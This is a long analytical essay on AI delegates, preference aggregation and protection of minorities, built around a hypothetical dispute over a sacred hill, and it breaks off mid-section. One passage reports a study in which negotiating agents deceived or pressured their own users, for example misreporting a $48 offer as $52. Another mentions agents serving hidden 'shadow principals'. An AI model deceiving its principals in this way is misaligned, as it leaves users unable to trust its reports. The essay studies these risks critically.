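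Short interviews may not teach an AI delegate enough about the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A delegate that misunderstood what a worshipper could accept might make a more serious mistake and give up something whose loss she would never forgive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good AI assistant should avoid carrying a person's preferences from one situation to another without good reason.

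AI systems may also make more mistakes about one side than the other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or in other languages. If older members of Tomas's community speak a rare dialect, their delegates may misrepresent them more often, even under a rule that gives everyone equal weight.

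### Drafting terms that both sides accept

The best-known trial of AI drafting tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system counted the predicted rankings like ballots. The members then ranked the best drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote new drafts in response.

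In 75 groups, participants compared a statement written by the machine with one written by a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional. In the main experiments, groups were also less divided afterwards. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. Groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so consulting each person privately may matter more than using AI.

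Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the machine gave to minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions got 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. Even so, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A separate online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, moved towards a common view on several questions but not on Brexit. The dispute over the hill is probably more like Brexit than like the voting age.

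Those sessions used a language model that is now several generations old. Newer models can read far more opinions at once, but better drafting won't necessarily make people trust one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, a critic accepts the statistics but wants AI to support the human and relational side of deliberation. Ruth and Tomas might approve the same text without ever having met anyone from the other community.

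A later project used similar methods during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes online talks among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. About 100 people first talked within their own groups and listed red lines, both acts they would refuse to commit and acts they wouldn't accept from the other side. The organisers then passed the points of agreement to the other groups. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said Israelis must not call for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

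One red line for Israeli Jews was justifying the attack of October 7th. People reviewing the list worried that this would also forbid discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was allowed. The communities on the hill could use a similar distinction. For example, Ruth could say that a temple once stood there without saying that the shrine has no right to be there.

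About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They wrote statements and voted on one another's, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast. One way the organisers chose statements was by their lowest level of agreement in any group:

score = the smallest of (share of group 1 that agrees, share of group 2 that agrees, …)

The table uses invented figures to apply this rule to the hill. The last column shows how a single vote would turn out if Ruth's community were three times as large as Tomas's.

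| Statement | Ruth's community | Tomas's community | Lowest agreement | Single vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both communities may pray on the hill | 95% | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Neither may build there without the other's consent | 70% | 88% | 70% | 75% |
| Ruth's community may rebuild its temple | 90% | 3% | 3% | 68% |

In the real dialogue, a language model turned the best statements into short, clear ones, and people from all sides reviewed them. The participants then held a final vote without AI. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement in every group, led by a ceasefire and the release of all hostages. Five messages to people in the region each won at least 84%.

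These figures are high for people on opposite sides of a war, but the participants had chosen to join and already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues also acknowledge that bland statements attract agreement more easily than concrete ones. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity won at least 93% agreement in every group, while a call to end the occupation and settlement expansion won 84% in the group that supported it least. The two communities on the hill could likewise agree to respect all faiths and still disagree about who locks the gate.

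### Groups, individuals and dissenters

Scoring statements by their lowest agreement in any community protects Tomas's community because it counts each community as one party, whatever its size. But somebody has to decide what the groups are. The organisers of the peacebuilders' dialogue thought that dividing participants into only Israelis and Palestinians would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel, so they made those citizens a third group. The hill might have a similar group, such as families with members in both communities.

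Being recognised as a group brings power. Under the lowest-agreement rule, each new group can block any statement. The organisers also ranked statements by their average score across groups. Under that method, Tomas's community could raise its share of the average from a half to two thirds by splitting into two recognised groups with identical opinions. Factions would therefore have a reason to exaggerate their differences.

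If there are many groups, the lowest-agreement rule can reject a good statement because one small group dislikes it, or because the software wrongly predicts that it will. So Konya and colleagues added a method from Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users add context to posts. It works out the sides from the pattern of votes:

predicted vote = general tendency to agree + this person's tendency to agree + this statement's general support + (this person's position × this statement's slant)

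If only Ruth's side likes a statement, the model attributes the votes on it mostly to the slant. If people on both sides like it, the model gives it high general support. This reduces the need to define groups in advance, but the model mainly captures the strongest divisions, so it can miss a small group with an unusual concern.

Even an agreement that most of a group supports could harm its dissenters. If 85% of Tomas's community approves the terms, the 1,500 people who don't might include the families who have looked after the shrine for generations. Community leaders could bargain away those families' homes on the hill in return for something most members want more. Giving every individual a veto would prevent this, but one zealot on either side could then stop any agreement.

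A mixed arrangement seems better than either extreme. The communities would bargain over the building, the prayer times and the money, but each person would keep some rights that her community couldn't trade away, such as safety, her home and a chance to pray. The shrine's keepers could keep their homes even if they lost a vote about the building. Personal delegates could also help dissenters find allies, so that members of both communities who mainly want quiet streets could bargain together even if their leaders refuse to speak to each other.

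### Paying for concessions

Side payments could settle some of the remaining disputes. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people could settle many disputes without a regulator. Suppose a factory's smoke does $1,000 of harm to a neighbour, and a filter costs $800. If the neighbour has a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because compensating him would cost more. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbour pays for the filter. The smoke stops in both cases, and the law affects only who pays.

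Bargaining takes time and effort, especially among many people. There are 100 million possible pairs of one member of Ruth's community and one member of Tomas's, so they can't all negotiate in person. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) proposes giving everyone a personal AI advocate that knows their wishes in detail and negotiates with millions of others in a split second. In one of its examples, a delivery truck pays more to use a street where a child with asthma lives, while a woman in labour gets a clear road to the hospital for free. On the hill, Ruth's advocate could offer Tomas's neighbours money to put up with festival traffic, and more to those who have small children or work at night.

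Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects negotiations that now cost $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, agree that AI agents will make it cheaper to search, communicate and write contracts. But they also expect agents to cause congestion and make prices harder to see, and they consider the overall effect on welfare an open question. Even if bargaining cost nothing, four problems would remain.

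#### Unequal starting rights

In Coase's example, the filter is installed no matter who has the legal right. But when people are poor, the outcome can depend on who has the right. Suppose Ruth's community would sell the hill for no less than $50 million if it owned it, but could raise only $2 million to buy it. Tomas's community is in the same position. Whichever community the law gives the hill to will keep it, because the other can't offer enough to buy it.

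Krier recognises the problem and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash. Krier would start from existing legal rights and leave any changes to democratic politics. That works for noise and parking, where most people accept the law as a starting point, but the dispute on the hill is largely about whose law was legitimate.

#### Private information

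Suppose Ruth's community wants to close a street of 100 households for its festival and would pay up to $8,000. Krier suggests that each household privately enter the least it would accept, and that software turn these amounts into a single take-it-or-leave-it price. He argues that honesty is the best strategy, because everyone gets the same payment and exaggerating can only make the deal less likely.

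This isn't true for the household that sets the price. If 99 households would accept $50 and one needs $70, the lowest payment that satisfies everyone is $70 each, or $7,000 in total. If that household claims to need $79, the total is $7,900, the festival still goes ahead, and the household gets $9 more. If it claims $81, the deal fails. Fixing the payment in advance would remove the reason to exaggerate, but Ruth's community might then offer only $60 to save money, and lose a deal that would have benefited everyone.

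The difficulty comes from what people hide, so faster delegates don't solve it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and neither can be sure that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A superintelligence that could read everyone's volition would know their true valuations, but people would have to give up the privacy that Krier wants their advocates to protect.

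#### Holdouts

One household might demand $10 million because it knows that the festival can't go ahead without its consent. Krier proposes charging people a percentage of the price they claim. At 1% a year, claiming $10 million would cost $100,000 a year, so few people would claim that much just to get a better deal. He would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose from the delay.

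These charges would discourage greedy holdouts on the street, but on the hill they would penalize people for being sincere. An old man who would refuse any sum for the shrine would have to name an infinite price and pay a percentage of it. The rule provides no way to distinguish him from someone who is bluffing, and it charges people more the more they care.

#### Values that people refuse to trade

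Many believers would treat an offer of money for the hill as an insult. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. Opposition fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession instead, such as giving up one of its own sacred claims. Reactions to real deals might differ, but the results suggest that delegates could make the conflict worse by starting with prices.

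An acknowledgement may achieve more than a payment. The demands that the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on included recognition of both sides' trauma. Tomas's community could acknowledge that the temple existed, and Ruth's could acknowledge that centuries of prayer have made the shrine holy too. But neither statement will help much if the other side suspects that an AI wrote it for its effect.

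Krier would use equal votes instead of money for some community values. If the two communities were the same size, a vote on the hill would probably end in a tie, and if one were larger, it would win.

### Agreeing on rules instead of results

The communities might find it easier to agree on rules than on whose claim is stronger. In the version of this idea that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call contractualist, AI systems should follow norms that people with different values have negotiated, and the norms should fit each system's job. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and personal assistants would serve their users without harming other people. Many systems could then serve different purposes, instead of one system trying to satisfy everybody's preferences as much as possible.

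A system that adds up preferences needs a common unit for how strongly people care. As with Ines and Marek's stars, the choice of unit could decide who gets the hill. A contractualist system needs rules that both sides can accept, rather than a common unit. The rules might be that neither side builds without the other's consent, that both may pray at set times, and that no delegate may threaten violence.

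Rules are easier to discuss than totals, and people can see whether a system is following them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect companies and governments to reject an AI that serves everyone impartially, because it conflicts with their own interests, whereas rules that benefit everyone involved give even selfish parties a reason to cooperate. But a system that only follows rules won't bring about an arrangement they forbid, even if it is much better and the communities could agree on it.

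It is also hard to decide what makes an agreement fair. On one account, everyone has to benefit compared with a fair starting position, but then someone has to decide who should own the hill at the start. On another, the rules need a justification that nobody can reasonably reject. Ruth believes God has forbidden leaving the shrine standing, so she rejects a rule that leaves it there. She and Tomas would disagree about whether her objection is reasonable, and someone would have to decide.

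If no agreement is possible, the system could follow the rules that people would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that when people's choices barely affect one another, they can each use their own AI system and lose only the benefits of cooperating. Ruth and Tomas can't do this, because helping Ruth build the temple means taking the shrine from Tomas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that disagreement is most dangerous in such cases, and hope that people will at least negotiate to avoid the worst results. Ruth and Tomas could agree not to fight over the hill and leave the rest unsettled.

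People may find fair rules by choosing them before they know how the rules will affect them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) tested this in five studies with 2,508 participants. Players in a game gathered wood with an AI assistant's help, and some had far fewer trees than others. Participants who didn't know which position they would have were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off player, and more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position. This method is harder to apply to Ruth's conflict, because asking her to imagine not knowing her religion removes the reason she cares about the hill.

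Companies have also asked the public about rules for their AI systems. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's. A model trained on the resulting rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and did about as well on language and mathematics. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge AI answers to contested questions. Their views mostly matched the company's written rules for its models, and the company changed some of the rules where they didn't. Both projects showed that ordinary people can help write such rules, but the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, and participants didn't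 have to give up anything they held sacred, such as a temple.

### When one side has the better delegate

If AI delegates negotiate the terms, each community will want the more capable delegate. In December 2025, AI agents in Project Deal traded real possessions on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting their users once trading began. Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that didn't lead to real exchanges. In two of the four versions, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

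People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, got worse deals than people represented by Opus. For the same item, sellers using Opus earned $2.68 more on average, and buyers using Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

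Users didn't seem to notice. They rated deals made by either model almost exactly 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time by chance. This was a small trial with volunteers from a single AI company. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier simulation study, also found that more powerful models can get better deals for buyers and sellers, and warned that this could increase economic inequality.

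Krier would give poor people a basic delegate at public expense, as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. This would be much better than having no delegate, but Haiku was also a basic delegate, and its users lost money to Opus. The communities would be safer if they agreed to use equally capable delegates. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues more broadly that somebody should mediate the design of AI agents to promote fairness and social welfare. On the hill, an independent mediator could check both delegates before the talks begin.

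An AI delegate that is as capable as the other side's may still not be loyal to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose goals an agent may serve alongside its user's. If the company behind Tomas's delegate hopes to win a building contract from Ruth's community, his delegate may concede too easily.

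A user's involvement can also change how the delegate behaves. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations covering seven games and eight AI models. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents with only written instructions. When the user sent only neutral messages, such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared. A proper conversation at the start, followed by neutral messages, produced a gain of 7%. So the deals improved because the user gave useful information, not just because a user was there.

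The largest gains came in games about a single price or sum of money. In two games where players divided several kinds of goods that they valued differently, having a user made no significant difference overall. Pan and colleagues point out that players in those games also need to find trades that help both sides. The talks about the hill are similar, because prayer times, keys and signs matter more to some people than to others.

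Misconduct towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers to create urgency, also roughly doubled when agents had users. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users. One told its user that a $48 offer from the other side was $52. This behaviour didn't lead to better deals, so a community that looked only at the final terms wouldn't detect it. Another language model played the user in every game, and both sides used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would react or what happens when the agents are unequal.

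### Signing and enforcing an agreement

A delegate that misreports a price could also misreport the terms for the hill, so both communities should read the full text and vote on it themselves, as the peacebuilders did in their final vote. Anthropic let its agents close deals without asking their users, but says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Suppose both communities approve an agreement that leaves the shrine standing, gives Ruth's community the hilltop on its festival days, and forbids new building without the consent of both. Ruth's community also promises to repair the road and puts $10 million into an account that a third party controls. If it kept the agreement, it could get $500,000 back each year for 20 years. The deposit would protect Tomas's community well at first, but by the last year Ruth's community would forfeit only $500,000 by breaking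 the agreement. A permanent deposit would avoid this, although Ruth's community might never get its money back.

Krier suggests this kind of automatic holding account for ordinary contracts, along with records of who keeps their word. He relies on courts and police for serious breaches. But if Ruth's community controls the government, Tomas can't count on its police to protect the shrine. Krier accepts that rulers can break their promises because nobody stands above them to enforce a contract. He hopes public records and automated audits would make breaking promises more politically damaging. They might deter secret bribery, but they won't deter a government that wants public credit for building the temple.

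A superintelligence could guard the hill reliably, which might make an agreement possible where neither side trusts the police. Each community would need to be sure that the other couldn't change the system's instructions alone, for example because any change required keys held by both. But if the agreement turned out to be unfair, the side that benefited could veto any revision, and the system would keep enforcing the original terms against the signers' grandchildren, who never agreed to them. Reopening the agreement every 25 years would give the grandchildren a say, but people on both sides might spend the years in between preparing for the next dispute.

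### Conditions that no trial has covered

These trials tested separate parts of the process. The Habermas Machine's groups looked for shared statements and weren't bound by a decision afterwards. The peacebuilders discussed a real war, but they agreed on demands and messages without giving up any land or rights. Anthropic's employees did give things up, but only things they had offered for sale, and nobody would have come to harm if the talks had failed. None of the trials had delegates settle a dispute over something sacred that only one side could have.

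The trials also involved small numbers of people, cooperative participants, or simulated users. The Habermas Machine's groups had about five members, and the peacebuilders' joint dialogue had about 120. None tested whether millions of delegates could reach a stable agreement, whether people would still accept it ten years later, or how a participant who really wanted to hurt the others would affect the talks. No delegate was much more capable than every human in the negotiation, so there is no evidence on whether people could supervise one that was.

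Researchers could test some of this on a smaller scale. For example, two congregations that share a hall and argue about festival dates could let AI delegates negotiate a binding timetable, with real money on deposit and one side using a weaker model. The researchers could check five years later who still used the hall and whether those who had voted against the timetable had left.

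## What happens to people with very little influence

If a superintelligence acts for everybody at once, almost everyone will have very little influence over it: changing one person's wishes would hardly change the outcome. There may also be nowhere else to go, whereas someone who loses a vote about a church hall can join another congregation. How bad it is for someone to have so little influence depends on why they have so little and on what everyone else wants.

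### Four ways to have almost none

Ruth has an equal share, which is tiny only because there are 8.3 billion people. If weights follow power, a farmer whose harvest nobody needs may have a thousandth of that share. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a run of wrong forecasts could reduce someone's weight to the same level. A digital mind created after the designers close their list has no weight. Members of a permanent minority have full votes, but the same majority always outvotes them.

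*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which humans become a permanent minority of voters. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and pledge their earnings to charity. They soon produce and consume most of the world's goods. Humans can still vote, but they have little political power even as a bloc.

An equal vote gives a person very little control over the result. In a yes-or-no vote where each of 8.3 billion people tosses a fair coin, one person decides the result only if the others tie. For n voters, the chance of that is about √(2/(πn)), or 9 in a million. If opinion leans even slightly to one side, a tie becomes far less likely.

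| Chance that each person votes yes | Chance that one vote decides the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 in a million |
| 50.001% | 1.7 in a million |
| 50.01% | 1 in 10⁷⁷ |

Nobody knows in advance exactly how voters will lean, so these figures are too precise for a real vote. If support could be anywhere from 45% to 55%, with every total equally likely, there are 830 million possible totals and only one is a tie, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 830 million.

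A 1 in 830 million chance of deciding the result could still be a good reason to vote for other people's sake. If the better result is worth one point to each of 8.3 billion people, voting for it is worth ten points on average. But if the vote is about whether to demolish Ruth's house, and nobody else cares much, she has the same small chance of saving just one house.

A person who rarely decides the result can still often get what she wants. In the coin-toss vote, each person is on the winning side 50.0004% of the time. But a member of a permanent minority is never on the winning side, even though her vote counts as much as anyone else's. So whether a person with very little influence gets what she wants depends almost entirely on whether other people want it too.

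### Whether abundance makes a small share enough

Dividing resources gives a person with a small share much more than voting does. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by Robin Hanson in which humanity would control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies by the time it met other expanding civilisations. At the low end, with 100 billion stars in each galaxy, an equal division gives:

100,000 × 100 billion ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 1.2 million stars per person

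At the high end, each person would get about 360 million. If nobody ever left the solar system, one person's equal share of the Sun's output would still be about 2,000 times the power all of humanity uses today, though nobody could capture all of it.

A long life, a large family and a house by the sea need far less than a million stars. The farmer with a thousandth of an equal share would have 1,200 stars, which is still more than enough. So a very low weight does little harm to wants that limited resources can fully satisfy, as long as the system divides resources in proportion to weight. A weight of zero is much worse, because the digital mind that the designers left out gets no stars.

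*Stratified Utopia* uses similar reasoning to defend its trade of near resources for distant ones, which gives people with linear wants 99% of the cosmos. The essay concedes that it is somewhat uncomfortable to call this fair when one side takes nearly all the stars, but argues that counting stars is a poor way to measure value. That is a good reply if people with everyday wants really don't care about distant galaxies, but it is less convincing if they accepted 1% because they lacked the influence to ask for more.

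Abundance can't satisfy every wish. Ines wants every star left untouched, but an equal share lets her protect only one in every 8.3 billion. High rank also stays scarce however many stars everyone owns. Nor does owning stars protect people from what others want done to them. If a billion people want the system to punish Ruth, and it gives weight to that wish, her property can't keep her safe, because the same system guards that property.

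The calculation also assumes that someone distributes the shares. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents an economic model of automation. In its optimistic case, automation raises total consumption, but low-skilled workers with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. They need to own part of the capital, receive transfers, or benefit from gains that reach everyone, such as lower prices. In another case, a tax that stopped automation altogether would support the wages of workers exposed to it but cut total consumption by about 15%.

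### Losing bargaining power when nobody needs one's work

People without wealth or high office still have some power today because others need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take this power away without any sudden takeover. According to the paper, people keep economies and governments serving human interests partly through deliberate action, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do so without intending to, because the economy and the state can't function without human work.

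In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms therefore mostly make things that people want, and people can buy them because they earn wages. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A state that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that the soldiers will refuse.

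If AI systems do the work and run the police and the army, and most taxes come from their owners' profits, these reasons weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human analysts falls behind its rivals. People might still vote, but politicians would depend on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

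Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if an economy grows from 100 to 10,000 while total wages double from 60 to 120, workers can buy twice as much, but their share of income falls from 60% to 1.2%.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The milder outcome could turn into this one if things in fixed supply, such as land, became too expensive. If land prices rose as fast as the economy while wages lagged far behind, a plot that used to cost one year's wages could cost fifty. AI companies could afford it but workers couldn't, even if entertainment and medical advice were almost free.

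Redistribution would help people financially, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them. A government funded by taxes on workers needs those workers to do well, but it would lose that incentive if it lived on AI profits instead. The researchers compare this with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

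The paper *Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI use now, while they still have a reason to care. It supports its comparison with oil-rich countries by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for free health care and many public jobs. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since most citizens live fairly well but have little say.

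Norway is a counterexample. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points out that Norway, a mineral-rich democracy, invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place, which supports the advice to act early. Norway is weaker evidence about a state that could also replace its soldiers and officials.

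*Resolving the automation paradox* questions whether a falling labour share is bad for workers at all. When each worker has more machines to work with, wages can rise even as a larger part of total income goes to the machines' owners. This may be true for years, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise during early automation and collapse before machines can do everything. Workers therefore can't tell from rising wages which of these paths they are on. *Resolving the automation paradox* also warns of political danger if workers don't own much of the capital.

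In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make things worse, and people watch their own decline without organising. He thinks this is unlikely, because English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He also expects countries to diverge, so a "global and permanent" decline seems to him too uniform. The European Union, for example, may handle job losses better than the United States because it has strong labour protections and social security.

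Jedlička is probably right that people won't wait quietly, and fear of what is coming could set off serious conflict well before AI can replace everyone. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work by withholding labour, and the screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts. His objection suggests that people could change course while others still need their work, but it doesn't show how they would regain power afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make late protests much harder.

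If a superintelligence gave everyone's wishes a fixed weight, people wouldn't need the bargaining power that their work gives them. But they would first need that power to get such a system. If they wait until nobody needs their work, they may have to accept whatever weight the owners of the machines offer.

### A say over wishes about oneself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg, who found the flaw in the moral parliament, argues that when a system combines billions of people's wishes, each person needs meaningful influence over which wishes about her it adopts. Cederborg thinks the size of her overall share is the wrong thing to look at. Some of the wishes will be about Steve, such as how he should live or whether he deserves to suffer. Steve has one vote in 8.3 billion on these, just as he does on what to do with a distant galaxy.

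In one of Cederborg's examples, a man named Dave cracks his knuckles and everyone else wants him to stop. A system that does what the group wants will make him stop, so it can't also let Dave decide. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends this to many proposed goals for a superintelligence. It treats them as versions of a "Group AI", one that does what a group wants, and argues that the problem lies in that idea rather than in the details of any version. Cederborg counts every form of CEV as a Group AI, along with a majority-vote AI that Elon Musk once suggested.

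A defender of CEV could reply that people who had thought about it would want everyone to control their own hands, so the system would leave Dave alone. They probably would want that, but Dave would then keep his freedom only as long as everyone else wanted him to have it. That may be enough protection when the issue is Dave's knuckles, but it is weak protection for someone whose neighbours believe that her religion is a crime.

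Cederborg considers the lack of such influence a decisive reason for almost anyone to oppose a Group AI. Whether it is decisive for a given person depends on how likely other people's considered wishes are to turn against her and how badly the system could then hurt her. If a future in which the system tried to hurt her would be 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, then any risk above about 1 in 1,000 makes the system worse for her than having none. Most people feel at least mild goodwill towards strangers, so someone could reasonably think her risk is lower. Members of widely hated groups have more reason to agree with Cederborg. Even for everyone else, the protection seems worth having if it requires giving up little.

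#### The proposed rule

Cederborg's suggested change to the parliament is that it takes a wish about a person into account only if at least one of these is true:

- the wish expresses concern for her well-being
- she would approve of the system taking it into account

The rule applies to everyone in the same way. It leaves some wishes out, so even a tiny amount of influence can be enough. Suppose Dave values cracking his knuckles at 100 points, and it irritates each of the other 8.3 billion people by a thousandth of a point. A system that adds everything up would count 8.3 million points against him and make him stop. The irritation isn't concern for Dave and he doesn't approve of it, so the rule leaves it out and only his 100 points remain.

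Cederborg presents this as the starting point for a large family of designs and doesn't define its terms in detail. In hard cases, much depends on those definitions.

#### Paternalism

Some people may want Dave to stop because they think he is damaging his joints. The rule counts their preference even though Dave objects, because it comes from concern for his well-being. With the numbers above, 100,000 worried people, or about one in 83,000, would be enough to cancel out his wish. If they are wrong about his joints, better information will change their minds, but if they are right, the rule does not protect Dave.

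Worse things than this can count as concern. In Sen's example, Ruth wanted to keep a novel from Marek because she thought it would corrupt him. Inquisitors have said they tortured heretics to save their souls, and some surely meant it. Cederborg says any common-sense reading of his terms removes the threat of maximum punishment, and few people would call endless torture concern for the victim. But a common-sense reading seems less certain to rule out a forced conversion that leaves the convert happy.

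The designers could define "well-being" by the person's own standards, so that Ruth's wish to improve Marek would count only if it served something he cares about. Or they could drop the first condition and rely on approval alone. That would protect Dave completely, but the system would ignore friends who want to stop a man from killing himself during a short depression, unless it went by what he would approve of once he recovered.

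A rule based on what Dave would approve of protects him as he is now only if the system keeps its extrapolation from his current views short or asks him. A system that extrapolates far enough may find a wiser version of Dave who approves of nearly anything.

#### Punishing criminals

Read literally, the rule would ignore most people who want a murderer in prison, because he doesn't approve of going there and they aren't thinking of his well-being. One way to keep people safe is to rely on wishes about potential victims. Ines wants nobody to kill her, and since this is a wish about Ines that she approves of, the system can act on it by stopping an attack on her. A superintelligence could often do that without locking anyone up.

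This leaves no room for punishing someone because he deserves it. Many readers will see that as an improvement, but very many people believe in deserved punishment, and the rule overrides their view without any argument that it is wrong. Those people might answer that the murderer did approve, because before he killed anyone he supported a law against murder that applied to everybody. The designers would then have to decide whether approval of a general law still counts after the person changes his mind.

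#### Children

A four-year-old doesn't approve of vaccinations or bedtime. The first condition is useful here because her parents' wishes count as concern for her. But the rule only determines which wishes to admit, not how to settle disagreements among people who are concerned for the same person. For example, Ruth and Marek both mean well, but Ruth wants her granddaughter to grow up under her religion's law, while Marek thinks the girl should learn how other people live.

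What the granddaughter would approve of as an adult depends on who raises her, so asking about it doesn't settle this. It might work better to use concern as the standard for people who can't yet decide for themselves and approval for everyone else, shifting gradually from one to the other as a child grows up. Somebody would still have to judge when a person can decide for herself, and could misuse that power to treat unpopular adults as children.

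#### Wishes that affect her indirectly

Marek wants a launch site where Ines's house stands. His wish is about rockets and he has nothing against Ines, so the rule allows it, even though she loses her home. A system serving many people who are indifferent to Ines could ruin her life without ever adopting a wish about her.

Widening the rule to cover anything that affects a person would make it too broad. Ines cares about every star, so settling any of them affects her, and nobody could launch a ship without her approval. Someone has to set a limit, which might reasonably include her body, her mind, her home and the people who depend on her, but not the stars. Cederborg's rule doesn't specify one.

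The wording of a wish can also hide whom it is about. "Punish all heretics" names nobody, and "keep our valley pure" doesn't mention people at all. The system would need to look at why someone holds a wish and whom it would hurt. People can also describe a wish about someone else as a wish about themselves. Dave's neighbour can say she only wants never to hear a knuckle crack. The system can't always reject such a description, because it protected Ines from murder by treating her wish as one about herself. Giving Dave and his neighbour separate rooms would solve their problem, but wishes of this kind will often leave the system with a real conflict to settle.

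### Rights, minimum shares and vetoes

Older ways of protecting people with little power fill some of these gaps. The table compares them with Cederborg's rule in five cases. The veto in the last column applies only to a person's own body and home.

| Case | Cederborg's rule | Fixed rights | Guaranteed minimum | Limited veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others want a heretic to suffer | Ignores the wish | Forbid the listed acts | No help | Blocks direct attacks |
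| Others want to improve Dave against his will | Little help | Help if the list covers it | No help | Blocks it |
| Marek's launch site would destroy Ines's house | No help | Help if the list covers homes | Pays for another house | Blocks it |
| Nobody needs the farmer's work | No help | No help | Supports him | No help |
| Others want to settle the stars that Ines wants untouched | No help | No help | Lets her protect a few | No help |

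#### Fixed rights

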